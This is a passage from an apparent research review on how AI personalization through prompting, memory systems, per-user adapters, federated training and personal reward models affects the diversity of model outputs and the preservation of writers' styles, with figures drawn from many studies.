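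Asking the model to keep the author's voice helped only superficially. It reduced the drop in performance for a classifier that counts words and character sequences, but LUAR still lost most of its ability to identify the author. Light rewriting did much less damage. On blogs, the word-and-character classifier's score fell 5 points after light rewriting, compared with 38.5 after heavy rewriting. Limiting what the model may change therefore seems to protect a writer's style better than asking it to preserve the voice in a full rewrite.

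van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, tested the same request on newer models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each revised 300 personal stories. Some prompts asked for an improved story with the same meaning, some for one that preserved the author's voice and emotional tone, and some simply for a rewrite. Across 13 measures of style, the average shift was 1.11 standard deviations for the plain request to improve and 0.76 for the request to preserve the voice, a reduction of 32%.

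The voice instruction roughly halved the increases in word length and emotional language, but it reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only about 10% to 15%. Contractions increased slightly with GPT and Claude, which may be an overcorrection. These models seem to associate a person's voice with an informal tone more than with less noticeable habits.

With the plain request, van Nuenen could match 14.3% of GPT's rewrites to the right original by style, compared with 1.7% for Claude, 1.0% for Gemini and 0.3% by chance. But the overall spread of Claude's rewrites was only 9% smaller than that of the originals. Much of the difficulty in matching them may therefore come from a shift that all the stories shared, as in the formality example, and not from the stories becoming alike. The rewrites may also have still differed from each other, but no longer in ways that reflected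 their authors.

When Malik and Awan pooled original blog posts by the same person, attribution accuracy among 20 authors reached 100% with eight posts. With rewritten posts, it levelled off at about 50%. Pooling averages out random errors, so the plateau suggests that the model changes each person's style systematically. The rewritten texts also became harder to tell apart, which points to some convergence in addition to a shared shift.

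### Style profiles, editing and the feeling of authorship

In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested the list of style traits with 176 people. GPT-4o read a short sample of each person's writing and extracted five characteristics, such as tone, formality and sentence structure. Participants could ask a text editor for suggestions of up to one sentence, and for half of them the editor added these characteristics to its prompts. Everyone wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a persona presented as a writing coach.

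On a seven-point scale, people felt less ownership of the proposal (by about 1.0 point) and the cover letter (by 0.85) than of the email. The coach therefore did not prevent the loss of ownership, although the comparison is imperfect because the three tasks differed. Style profiles raised ownership by 0.43 points, and this evidence is more reliable because the profiles were assigned at random.

The profiles also increased the share of the final text that came from AI by about five percentage points, from roughly 30%. The study did not measure how similar different people's texts were, and profiles could make them more or less similar. Suggestions in a person's own register should keep users' texts distinct, but people who feel comfortable with suggestions accept more of them. Without profiles, the suggestions often used stock phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative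 mindset".

Writers can also restore their style by hand. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people worked on texts for which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apology letters. They wrote some texts from scratch and produced the others by editing drafts from OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers used LUAR to compare texts by different people.

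Edited texts were more alike than unassisted ones by 1.42 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), and less alike than the raw drafts by 0.69. If the similarity scores are normally distributed, a random pair of edited texts would be more alike than a random pair of unassisted texts about 84% of the time. Judging by the two effect sizes, editing recovered roughly a third of the variety that the drafts had lost.

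The variety that editing restored partly reflected the writers' individual styles. Their changes moved the drafts closer to their own unassisted style than to other participants' styles, so they weren't just making the text sound generically human. Even so, an edited text remained closer in style to other people's edited texts than to its editor's unassisted writing. Each person wrote their unassisted texts for different tasks, which may have exaggerated this gap.

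The participants did not perceive that gap, rating the edited texts as just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone (*g* = 0.01). Their ratings correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores (*r* = 0.244). Fifty-eight of the 81 said they would prefer to edit AI drafts for such writing in future. A writing service that relied on user satisfaction could therefore conclude that it had preserved people's voices while their texts were becoming more alike.

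### How much variety returns, and whose it is

Prompting can make the outputs for different people differ considerably. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports that adding invented author biographies lowered the average similarity between AI-written stories by more than 0.1, although the prompts also included genre expectations and planning instructions. Within each genre, the AI stories were on average more varied than human ones, but this variety did not come from any real user.

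Giving a model samples of real people's writing does not guarantee that its output will vary in the way their writing does, either. In Gupta and Ishihara's two-dimensional plots, the imitations by four of the six models were spread about as widely as the human reviews, but most models' imitations occupied a largely separate region. A classifier could tell whether a review was by a person or by a particular one of the six models with 87% accuracy, so each model had kept a recognisable style of its own, even though it was imitating 100 different people and varied that style from one to the next.

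How much between-user diversity prompting restores therefore depends on the kind of diversity. A prompt can easily change a reply's persona, subject or ideas, which is enough if the aim is only to stop everyone receiving the same suggestion. For personal style, the best evidence comes from attribution tests on sample-based imitations, which recovered about 60% of the missing signal for emails but only a quarter to a third for forum posts and blogs. Those figures probably overstate the recovery of style, because the classifiers also used content. Adding more samples brought little further improvement, so a longer prompt is unlikely to recover the rest.

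## Giving an assistant a memory of its user

Few people will paste a self-description and writing samples into every new chat. An assistant with a memory collects this information itself and reuses it, so it could in principle stop giving everyone the same answer. The evidence so far shows that memory makes the answers each person gets more repetitive, but its effect on how much answers vary between people is largely unmeasured.

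### How a memory works

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, describe three steps:

1. **Writing.** The system stores past conversations, or facts and preferences that it extracts from them.
2. **Retrieval.** When a new request arrives, the system searches the store for related items, typically by comparing embeddings.
3. **Answering.** The system adds those items to the context, and the model replies.

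Memory changes the distribution of the model's replies from π(y|q) to π(y|q,r), where y is the reply, q is the request and r is the retrieved material.

ChatGPT originally saved memories only during a conversation, and usually needed a strong cue such as "remember". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming", which builds memories from the chat history. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, if someone once said they like Thai food, ChatGPT may take that into account when they later ask what to have for lunch.

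Users rarely choose what the system stores. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 volunteers. They found no request to remember anything in 96% of cases, although 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that 95% of 7,051 memory updates were automatic.

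### How one preference takes over

In one *MemBubble* case, a user writing in French had praised the jazz guitarist Pat Metheny as a genius who opened new musical horizons. The test request was "Name one musician to represent a country at a cultural diplomatic event."

Without memory, GPT-5.6 Luna named Yo-Yo Ma in seven of ten replies and Fela Kuti, A.R. Rahman and Burna Boy once each, which gives an entropy of 1.36 bits. It named Metheny in all ten replies with four of the five memory systems, reducing the entropy to zero, and in nine replies with the fifth. Metheny is an American guitarist, but four replies under one system put France beside his name, perhaps because the user wrote in French.

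Metheny is an acceptable answer, but the request was not about the user's taste. Using personal information where a request does not call for it is known as over-personalization.

### The MemBubble benchmark

Tan and colleagues built 1,000 such cases from two public collections of real conversations with chatbots. Language models extracted a preference from each conversation, checked it against the user's words and identified its category, such as "musician". Another model then wrote a request in the same category but for a different situation, without seeing the preference. The researchers mixed the original conversation with up to 50 randomly chosen ones in the same language to imitate a long history.

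Six models answered each request ten times at temperature 1.0. They had either no memory, the full history in the context, or one of five memory systems. A language model grouped replies that gave the user essentially the same thing. Its groupings agreed with two human annotators' almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

On average, the memory systems cut the number of distinct answers by 25.0% and entropy by 34.1% compared with no memory. All ten replies gave the same answer in about 34% of cases with memory, compared with 6% without it. Supplying the full history caused no loss of diversity on average.

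| Condition | What the system draws on | Distinct answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every past conversation | +1.8% | +2.4% |
| MemoryOS | Recent dialogue, related passages and a user profile | −16.5% | −21.8% |
| NaiveRAG | Whole past conversations similar to the request | −17.1% | −22.8% |
| MemoryBank | Dialogue, event summaries and a portrait of the user | −28.6% | −39.6% |
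| A-Mem | Annotated notes linked to each other | −28.7% | −39.9% |
| mem0 | Short extracted facts | −33.9% | −46.7% |

The next table shows how many answers out of ten were distinct for each model. The last column, calculated from the published results, averages the results for the five memory systems.

| Model | No memory | Full history | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 3.67 | 3.54 | 2.47 |
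| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.56 | 3.50 | 2.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.58 | 2.87 | 2.54 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 3.05 | 3.55 | 2.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.82 | 3.15 | 2.19 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.30 | 2.47 | 1.99 |

Gemini lost the least, but it also had the least variety to begin with. Claude Haiku is an exception to the finding about full histories. It lost about a fifth of its distinct answers when given the whole history, roughly as many as with NaiveRAG and more than with MemoryOS.

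These percentages probably overstate the loss on everyday requests, because the benchmark favours requests where memory is likely to reduce variety. The researchers kept a request only if five replies from GPT-5.6 Luna without memory had an entropy of at least 1.4 bits, which requires at least three different answers, none given more than twice. The stored preference also had to be a natural answer to the request.

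### What extraction and retrieval each contribute

The full history contains the same preference as the memory, so having the information available does not by itself narrow a model's answers. Tan and colleagues conclude that the processing matters. NaiveRAG retrieves old conversations in their original words and extracts nothing, yet it still reduced variety, so selecting relevant material must be enough to cause some of the loss.

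Another experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna varied how many items each system retrieved. The table shows how the number of distinct answers changed compared with no memory.

| System | 1 item | 5 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaiveRAG | −1.27 | −0.85 | −0.88 |
| MemoryBank | −1.15 | −1.13 | −1.00 |
| A-Mem | −1.29 | −1.33 | −1.07 |
| mem0 | −1.13 | −1.24 | −1.16 |

One whole conversation narrowed the answers about as much as one extracted note. Adding four more conversations weakened the effect, but adding four more notes did not. A likely explanation is that the extra conversations surround the preference with unrelated text, while extraction removes that text and leaves a list of short statements about the user.

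The length of the history had a similar effect. The four systems that build a memory lost 1.24 to 1.39 distinct answers when the store held only the conversation containing the preference, and 0.40 to 0.93 when it also held up to 100 other conversations.

Dilution may also cause a model to overlook the preference among up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated chat, in which case its answers stay varied because they are hardly personalized. In the main experiment, conditions that lost more variety also had more replies that mentioned the preference. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, which they could have done by padding the extracted notes with unrelated text to the length of the full history.

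### What users can do about it

Tan and colleagues tested several fixes that a user might try:

- Rewording the request ten ways raised entropy in every condition, including those without memory, so the gap remained.
- An instruction to give each user a novel answer had little effect alone and added only slightly to the gain from rewording.
- Raising GLM's temperature above 1.0 brought limited gains.
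- More reasoning by GPT-6 Sol tended to reduce variety slightly.

They did not test verbalized sampling. The simplest fix is to turn memory off when looking for ideas, which ChatGPT's settings allow. This should return the model to its usual range of answers, though that range is narrow too.

A better memory system would ignore irrelevant preferences. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested this with single preferences that a model should ignore, use as one consideration or follow entirely. When the preference should have been ignored, people chose correctly 86% of the time and four models only 6% to 38%, even though the prompt told the models to judge whether it applied. In one example, a user asks for audio to fall asleep to, and the assistant suggests fast tracks because it remembers that the user likes strong rhythms.

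Feng and colleagues also developed a method in which the model checks, for each of several possible intentions behind a request, whether a person with that intention would have worded the request this way. For example, someone who wanted their usual music at bedtime would probably have said so. The method reduced the severity of errors by 26% compared with the best alternative and resolved about 80% of the failures collected from a commercial assistant. The study scored errors but not the spread of answers, so it is unknown whether the method also restores variety.

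Developers still have reasons to make memory stronger. In OpenAI's internal tests of its 2026 memory upgrade, adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. Because this kind of score rewards using preferences, a second test is needed to check whether the assistant leaves them out when it should.

People do not reliably prefer more personalized answers either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators preferred the answer written with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%. When the prompt pushed the model to personalize more, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The result varied by model, with annotators favouring answers with memory for GPT and Claude but answers without it for Gemini.

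### Whether earlier studies agree

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, had already found narrowing with a different method. They combined 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice, such as ideas for extra income. For each request, they pooled the suggestions from all the profiles and had a language model mark which ones would be useful to each person. On average, 13 models included 81.3% of these useful suggestions without personal information, 55.0% with retrieved conversations, 43.5% with a profile and 39.6% with both.

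As in *MemBubble*, a condensed profile and retrieved conversations both narrowed the advice, and the profile narrowed it more. The size of the effect is less certain. The paper's own regression estimates a loss of only 5.5 percentage points for a profile and 2.5 for retrieved conversations. The conversations were also synthetic, a weakness that *MemBubble* was designed to fix.

Asking a model to first consider whether it needed the personal information helped only a little. GPT-5.4 mini's share of useful suggestions rose from 39.1% to 45.4%, still far below the 86.5% it reached with no personal information. People may not notice what is missing. Annotators rated the answers' usefulness at 4.6 out of 5 without personal information and 4.3 with both kinds.

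In Feng's study, models rarely ignored a relevant preference, but they often restricted their answers to a preference when general suggestions would have been appropriate. In all three studies, models overused what they knew about a user, but only *MemBubble* measured how this changes the distribution of answers across several working memory systems.

### Variety across users

*MemBubble* measures within-user diversity. Each case pairs one history with its own request, so the study cannot show whether different users' answers move apart.

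Memory could raise or lower the entropy of answers pooled across users. Suppose ten users ask for a musician and memory makes the model always name each user's favourite, so that each user's own answers have zero entropy. If all ten favourites differ, the pooled answers have an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, compared with 1.36 bits in the Metheny example without memory. If eight users share a favourite and the other two each have their own, the pooled entropy is only about 0.9 bits.

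To measure how much memory makes replies differ between users, researchers would need to send the assistant the same request with each of many users' memories and sample several replies per user. The between-user part of the variation is the entropy of the pooled replies minus the average entropy per user. Small samples inflate this difference because they make each user's replies look less varied than they are. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with memory off. If nothing else differs between users, the true difference is then zero, so any difference they measure shows the size of the inflation.

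Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) come closest to this measurement in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*. They asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same questions into their own accounts. They then compared the answers with those the same models gave to repeated requests through the developer interface, without information about any user. The answers real users received were more varied on all nine requests for recommendations, by all three measures. When asked to recommend five companies, the models included Tesla in 93% of answers through the developer interface but in 35% of answers to real users.

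This is encouraging evidence that answers in real use are less uniform than laboratory tests suggest. But each user supplied only one answer per question, so the study cannot separate differences between users from the variation each user would get by asking again. The gain also may not come from memory, since a consumer app may differ from the developer interface in its instructions, settings and access to other data. The models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. Repeating the questions in the same accounts with memory off would remove most of these doubts.

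Giving users different answers is not always desirable. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that, for the request about extra income, the models steered young people towards online surveys and small digital tasks, women towards crafts, and people in poor health away from consulting. These differences count as between-user diversity, but they follow stereotypes and mean that users miss useful options.

A memory shared between users might have the opposite effect. *From Personal to Collective* (2025) adds a shared memory to each person's own and reports more diverse output for highly active users. Because everyone draws on the same shared material, it could make each user's answers more varied but different users' answers more alike.

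### Whether memory makes people more reliant

Memory could also affect variety by making users more willing to accept an assistant's suggestions. Akbulut and colleagues tested this on participants who had spent five days getting relationship advice. The participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip and could copy from 20 prepared AI suggestions, half of them impossible. They believed plausible answers would earn them a bonus.

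Neither personalized group accepted more impossible suggestions than the group without personalization. The memory group accepted about half a plausible suggestion more on average (*d* = 0.17, *p* = 0.027), but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests. If the effect is real, it would slightly reduce variety, because everyone saw the same 20 suggestions and copying more of them makes people's lists more alike.

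After the first day, both personalized groups reported being less inclined to follow the assistant's advice. The memory group's assistant had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalize may have put people off. Willingness to follow advice then rose in all three groups, including the one whose assistant remembered nothing.

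## Training a model on one person's writing or preferences

Prompts and memory leave a model's weights unchanged, and adding more writing samples to a prompt soon stops improving the imitation. Training can draw on far more of a person's text, because the text doesn't have to fit into the context every time the model answers. Training can also use the person's judgements of which reply is better. There are four main approaches to training.

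| Approach | What is stored for each user | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | A complete copy of the model | Ideally whole books | Repeating memorised passages, losing general ability |
| Separate adapter | A small set of added weights | Thousands of words or more | Too little text, or learning topics in place of style |
| Shared adapter with a private part | The private part | Less per user, if many users take part | Averaging out individual style |
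| Personal reward model | A few weights, or a whole reward model | Judgements of pairs of replies | Too few judgements to tell users apart |

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so it requires the most storage and computation. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites evidence that training adapters teaches a model less new material than full fine-tuning but changes its existing behaviour less. Prolonged training on a narrow set of texts can damage a model's ability to follow instructions unless developers mix in general text.

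### Fine-tuning on an author's books

The best evidence that training can capture a style comes from imitations of famous authors. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes imitate 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same prompt, which included 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style.

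The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 living authors and split them into passages. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage, then fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model for each author to write the passages from their descriptions. Readers compared AI excerpts with the human imitations without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the AI excerpt. The figures for prompting are calculated from the published odds ratios.

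| Readers | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| 28 trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| 516 general readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| 516 general readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

The published odds ratios look more dramatic than these percentages. For trained writers' judgements of style after fine-tuning, the ratio is 8.16, which is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one. This division squares the ordinary odds, which are less than 3 to 1 when writers choose the AI excerpt 74% of the time.

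Readers' preference for AI on style was higher after fine-tuning than with prompting for 29 of the 30 authors, by a median of 34 percentage points. No reader compared a prompted excerpt with a fine-tuned one, the two conditions used different models, and each fine-tuned model supplied only one excerpt, but the difference is too consistent to dismiss. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so training seems to have removed much of the style that AI texts share. That should make the 30 models' outputs less alike, but the study tested how well each model matched its author and did not measure how much the models' outputs differed from one another.

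Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. More text from an author did not produce better imitations. But at $25 per million training tokens, even the cheapest model used nearly 900,000 tokens, far more than most people have written in a consistent style.

Chakrabarty and colleagues checked that the excerpts did not repeat the training text. However, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning on an author's books can lead a model to reproduce long passages it memorised in pretraining, including passages by other authors.

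### A separate adapter for each user

The most common kind of adapter uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here r, the rank, is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α scales the update. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain 65,536 at rank 8.

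Small adapters trained on modest amounts of text have had much weaker results than the author models. In *Small Is Enough*, Chakravorty (2026) used a single laptop GPU to train adapters on 414 paragraphs from one scientist's papers. Three small models paraphrased each paragraph, and the adapters learned to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. Model judges rated the rewritten paragraphs 22% less AI-like than the paraphrases, but measures such as sentence length and punctuation barely moved closer to the scientist's own.

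A classifier gave the rewritten text only a 0.51 to 0.53 probability of being the scientist's. Even a high score would have been weak evidence of personal style, because the classifier had learned to separate the scientist's paragraphs from AI paraphrases, not from other people's writing. Some of the papers also had co-authors, so the training text mixed several styles.

Another obstacle is that an adapter can reduce its training error by learning what a person writes about. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, describe an author's text as a combination of two distributions, one over content and one over ways of expressing a given content. The training text doesn't separate the two. If a blogger always writes about football, mentioning football is an easy way to resemble the blogger.

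In their remedy, a model first rewrites the author's passages as plain statements with the same content. The researchers train an adapter on these statements to find which directions in the model's internal activations matter most for content. They then discard that adapter, remove those directions from the activations, and train a second adapter on the original passages. This makes the second adapter rely more on style. They remove only some content directions because removing all of them would leave the model unable to write about anything. In their tests, the method imitated style better than rival methods and copied less of the training text.

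*Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) reports that separate adapters for each user fit that person's past style so closely that they stop following instructions to write differently. Someone who usually writes casually might then struggle to get a formal letter.

### How much of an adapter is personal

Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* that separately trained adapters have much in common. Just 32 directions from one group of users' adapters, 0.8% of the number available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the squared size of the changes in other users' adapters. Random directions accounted for less than 1%.

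They therefore built a system that learns a bank of shared components and chooses which to combine based on a user's history and current request. Training for that user adjusts only eight numbers, compared with 4.19 million in a private adapter. The system beat eight alternatives, including private adapters, on all 12 measures across six tasks.

Another way to reuse what users have in common is a hypernetwork, a model that generates another model's weights. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) uses one to produce an adapter from a user's profile in a single step, with no training for that user. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) compares generated and separately trained adapters with a single shared adapter. On one measure, the separately trained adapters outperformed the shared one for only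 56% to 60% of users, while the generated adapters did so for 70% to 87%. On a second measure, the separately trained adapters helped nearly everyone, but by less than 0.4%.

These scores measure how well a system predicts each user's choices or text. A shared adapter can score almost as well as private ones if most users want similar things, so a small gain in accuracy doesn't show whether users' outputs became more different from each other.

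### FAVoR: sharing skill and keeping style private

Federated learning lets users train a shared adapter without handing over their text. Each person's device trains a copy of the adapter and uploads only the changes to its weights, which a server averages. Averaging can cancel out individual habits. If one author's changes make long sentences more likely and another's make them less likely by the same amount, the averaged changes leave the likelihood of long sentences as it was.

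Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAVoR*, call the result author-style homogenisation, meaning that the text remains fluent but its authors become harder to tell apart. Their method keeps part of each author's training out of the average. In the main experiment, with 50 bloggers and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, each round had four steps:

1. The server sends the shared adapter to 12 authors' devices.
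2. Each device trains its copy to continue the author's posts, with a penalty for moving far from the server's version.
3. Starting from that copy, the device trains a personal adapter. It stores the difference between the two, called the residual.
4. The device uploads only the change to the shared adapter, and the server averages the 12 changes.

When the author wants text, the device adds the residual back to the copy of the shared adapter from which it was trained.

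The third step also uses a style encoder, which the researchers trained beforehand on texts by 50 other bloggers. It converts a text into a unit-length vector of 256 numbers. During training, each blogger had a reference direction, and the encoder learned to place texts close to their own blogger's direction. The researchers made this harder by adding 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees) to the angle between a text and its blogger's direction before comparing it with the angles to the other bloggers' directions. This pushes texts by the same blogger into a tight group.

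The device averages the encoder's vectors for the author's posts to get a target direction, q. As the personal adapter learns to predict the author's words, a small temporary network turns the model's internal states into a vector, z, in the same space. After a short warm-up, the adapter minimises

prediction loss + 0.3 × (1 − cos(z, q))

The second term is the alignment loss, which is zero when z and q point the same way.

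To test the method, the researchers gave each author's model the openings of posts it had not seen. They assigned each continuation to the author whose average style vector was closest. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. They also calculated the AUC, the probability that two continuations for the same author are more alike in style than two for different authors. An AUC of 0.5 would mean the authors were indistinguishable. The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 authors of stories on Reddit.

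| Training method | Blogs, correct author | Blogs, AUC | Reddit, correct author | Reddit, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging (FedAvg) | 19.9% | 0.680 | 13.4% | 0.658 |
| Personal adapter kept close to a shared one (Ditto) | 27.8% | 0.763 | 39.2% | 0.818 |
| Mixture of shared and local adapters (FedDPA) | 29.4% | 0.749 | 35.7% | 0.803 |
| FAVoR | 40.3% | 0.824 | 56.1% | 0.900 |
| Each author alone, with the alignment loss | 40.2% | 0.828 | – | – |

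The AUC directly compares variety between users with variety within each user's own texts, which an accuracy score for predicting preferences does not do. The same encoder helped train and evaluate FAVoR, which could have inflated the result. But FAVoR also scored higher than Ditto with a second encoder, trained on different bloggers, and on three measures unrelated to either encoder. The gains were smaller on those three measures, which compared authors who write about the same topic. For example, one AUC was 0.748 with Ditto and 0.771 with FAVoR.

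The alignment loss contributed little. Without it, FAVoR's accuracy on blogs was 37.7%, and chance could explain the difference from the full method (*p* = 0.225). Most of the benefit came from keeping the residual out of the average, which is the simpler part of the method.

It is less clear that pooling removes style the model would otherwise have had. In a single run with a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, the continuations matched the right author 21.9% of the time after simple averaging and 20.7% with no training. The opening of a post already contains some of its author's style, which even an untrained model can continue. Pooled training seems mainly to have failed to add personal style, rather than erased what was there.

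### What FAVoR costs and whether sharing is necessary

The loss of text quality appears small. On blogs, BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to the author's real continuation, was 0.815 with FAVoR and 0.819 with simple averaging. On Reddit, FAVoR scored slightly higher. Overall quality ratings from a model judge did not differ significantly between methods, but they were all between 2.1 and 2.4 out of 5, so none of the methods produced good text. The comparison with Ditto is also too imprecise to rule out a loss of 0.4 points.

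People could recognise the style too. Three annotators read excerpts by two authors and decided which author a new text resembled. They were right 91.7% of the time for FAVoR's continuations, 68.3% for Ditto's and 93.3% for the authors' own posts. The check covered only 20 continuations from each method, and the annotators may have relied on topics as well as style.

Purely local training is the most important comparison because it needs no server and no other users. It matched FAVoR with 50 bloggers and did better with 100, where the correct author was identified 55.5% of the time, compared with 44.1% for FAVoR. If the only goal is to keep people's styles distinct, someone with enough text has little reason to join a shared system.

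Sharing an adapter across authors helps more with new authors, whose writing wasn't used to train it. Han and colleagues trained a shared adapter on 40 authors, then adapted it to ten others using eight texts from each. The adapted versions produced text that matched the right author 64.1% of the time, compared with 42.5% for adapters trained only on the new author's eight texts. With 16 or 24 texts per author, neither approach was reliably better.

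The 50 bloggers in the main experiment supplied an average of about 18,000 words each. Training took about four and a half hours on four consumer graphics cards, and each residual takes up about 114 megabytes on the author's device. Keeping text on the device does not guarantee privacy, because the uploaded changes may still contain traces of memorised text.

### Rewards fitted to one person

Personal rewards avoid the averaging in the holiday example. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a case where one user prefers a formal reply and another a casual one. A single reward scores the two replies about equally, while a personal reward ranks each user's preferred reply higher.

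Most people will not judge enough replies to train a reward model from nothing, so many methods learn a few shared dimensions from all users and a set of weights for each one:

R_u(y) = w_u1 v₁(y) + … + w_uK v_K(y)

Here v₁(y) to v_K(y) are the scores of reply y on K shared dimensions, and the weights w_u1 to w_uK record how much user u cares about each. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) explains that LoRe, which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025, works this way. LoRe fits the dimensions and weights with the usual Bradley–Terry formula.

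*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) traces this family of methods to work from 2024 that represented each user by hidden variables or as a mixture of types. Its theoretical analysis identifies how diverse the users must be for the shared structure to work. If all the training users agree on some dimension, the system cannot learn how a later user might differ on it.

The amount of data per user varies widely. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used one dataset of 1,287 people, with an average of six conversations each, and another of 40 people, with 50 to 150 judged pairs from each person used for training.

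Personal rewards can shift variety from within each user's replies to between users without changing the total. Suppose the formal and casual replies were equally likely before training, and each user's reward is 2 higher for the reply they prefer. The average reward across users is the same for both replies, so a model trained on it gives everyone each reply half the time. That is 1 bit of entropy, all within users. Training on personal rewards with a β of 1 gives each user their preferred reply 88% of the time. The total is still 1 bit, but 0.53 bits are now within users and 0.47 between them. With a β of 0.1, each user gets their preferred reply almost every time, and almost the whole bit is between users. Personal rewards therefore do not prevent mode collapse, because a weak penalty can still leave each user with a collapsed model.

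Studies of personal rewards have mostly measured accuracy:

- *PersRM-R1* (2025) tested whether reward models could pick the text that fits a particular person. InternLM2-7B-Reward, an existing general-purpose reward model, scored between 64% and 69% on three test sets, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models did better.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses pairs in which both replies are good but only one follows the user's own criteria. Its scores predicted how well a reward model would work in practice better than earlier benchmarks did.
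- Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, trained one shared model on the preferences of simulated users. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 53% accuracy, while leading commercial models scored 37% to 48%.

None of these scores measures diversity between users. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) trains a separate model for each user, but its objective is average satisfaction, with no term for how much the users' outputs differ. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) also found that none of the personalization systems it reviewed measured whether differences between people in the same group were preserved.

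### Whether small datasets can add anything new

A person's data may also be too sparse to change what a model prefers. Fortier and colleagues found that a single training example could strengthen an image the model already favoured, whereas an implausible image needed five to seven repetitions. This suggests that training on one person's writing will pick up their habits more easily than their ideas. Someone who ends most posts with "lol" supplies hundreds of examples, but may use an original metaphor only once. Two users' models could write in recognisably different styles while both still compare time to a river. They would pass FAVoR's tests, which measure style.

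That experiment used general instruction data with only a few metaphors added, so it may underestimate what training entirely on one person can do. The models fine-tuned on whole books did lose many of their usual clichés. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also shows mathematically that small datasets do not always make a model more repetitive. Let p be the person's distribution of answers to a request, q the trained model's, and C the probability that two answers match. Averaged over many training runs,

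C(q) − C(p) = V + ‖b‖² + 2p·b

V is the variance of the model's probabilities between runs, and b is the difference between their average and the person's probabilities. The first two terms can only add repetition, while the last can add or remove it, depending on where the model started.

Suppose a person uses three images 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, so that C(p) is 0.38. If too little training leaves the model using them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time on average, it exaggerates the person's favourite. The second and third terms each add 0.14, and C(q) is at least 0.66. If instead the person uses them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time and the model averages 50%, 30% and 20%, the third term is −0.42, and the model is more varied than the person unless V is large.

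More data should reduce the error in both cases, but p is hard to observe for an individual. The surveys in that paper collected many people's answers to each question, while one person seldom answers the same request more than once. To check whether a personal model has the right amount of variety, researchers would need to collect several answers to the same request from one person, far enough apart in time that the person isn't just recalling the previous answer.

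## Predicting the effect of personalization on a whole population

Tests of prompts, memory and individual training mostly cover one user or one writing task at a time, so they cannot show what happens when a whole population writes with assistants for years and the assistants learn from what people write. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model. The model predicts that personalization preserves differences between people's styles, but its formulas imply that most of the benefit comes only when personalization is nearly complete.

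### How authors and assistants influence each other

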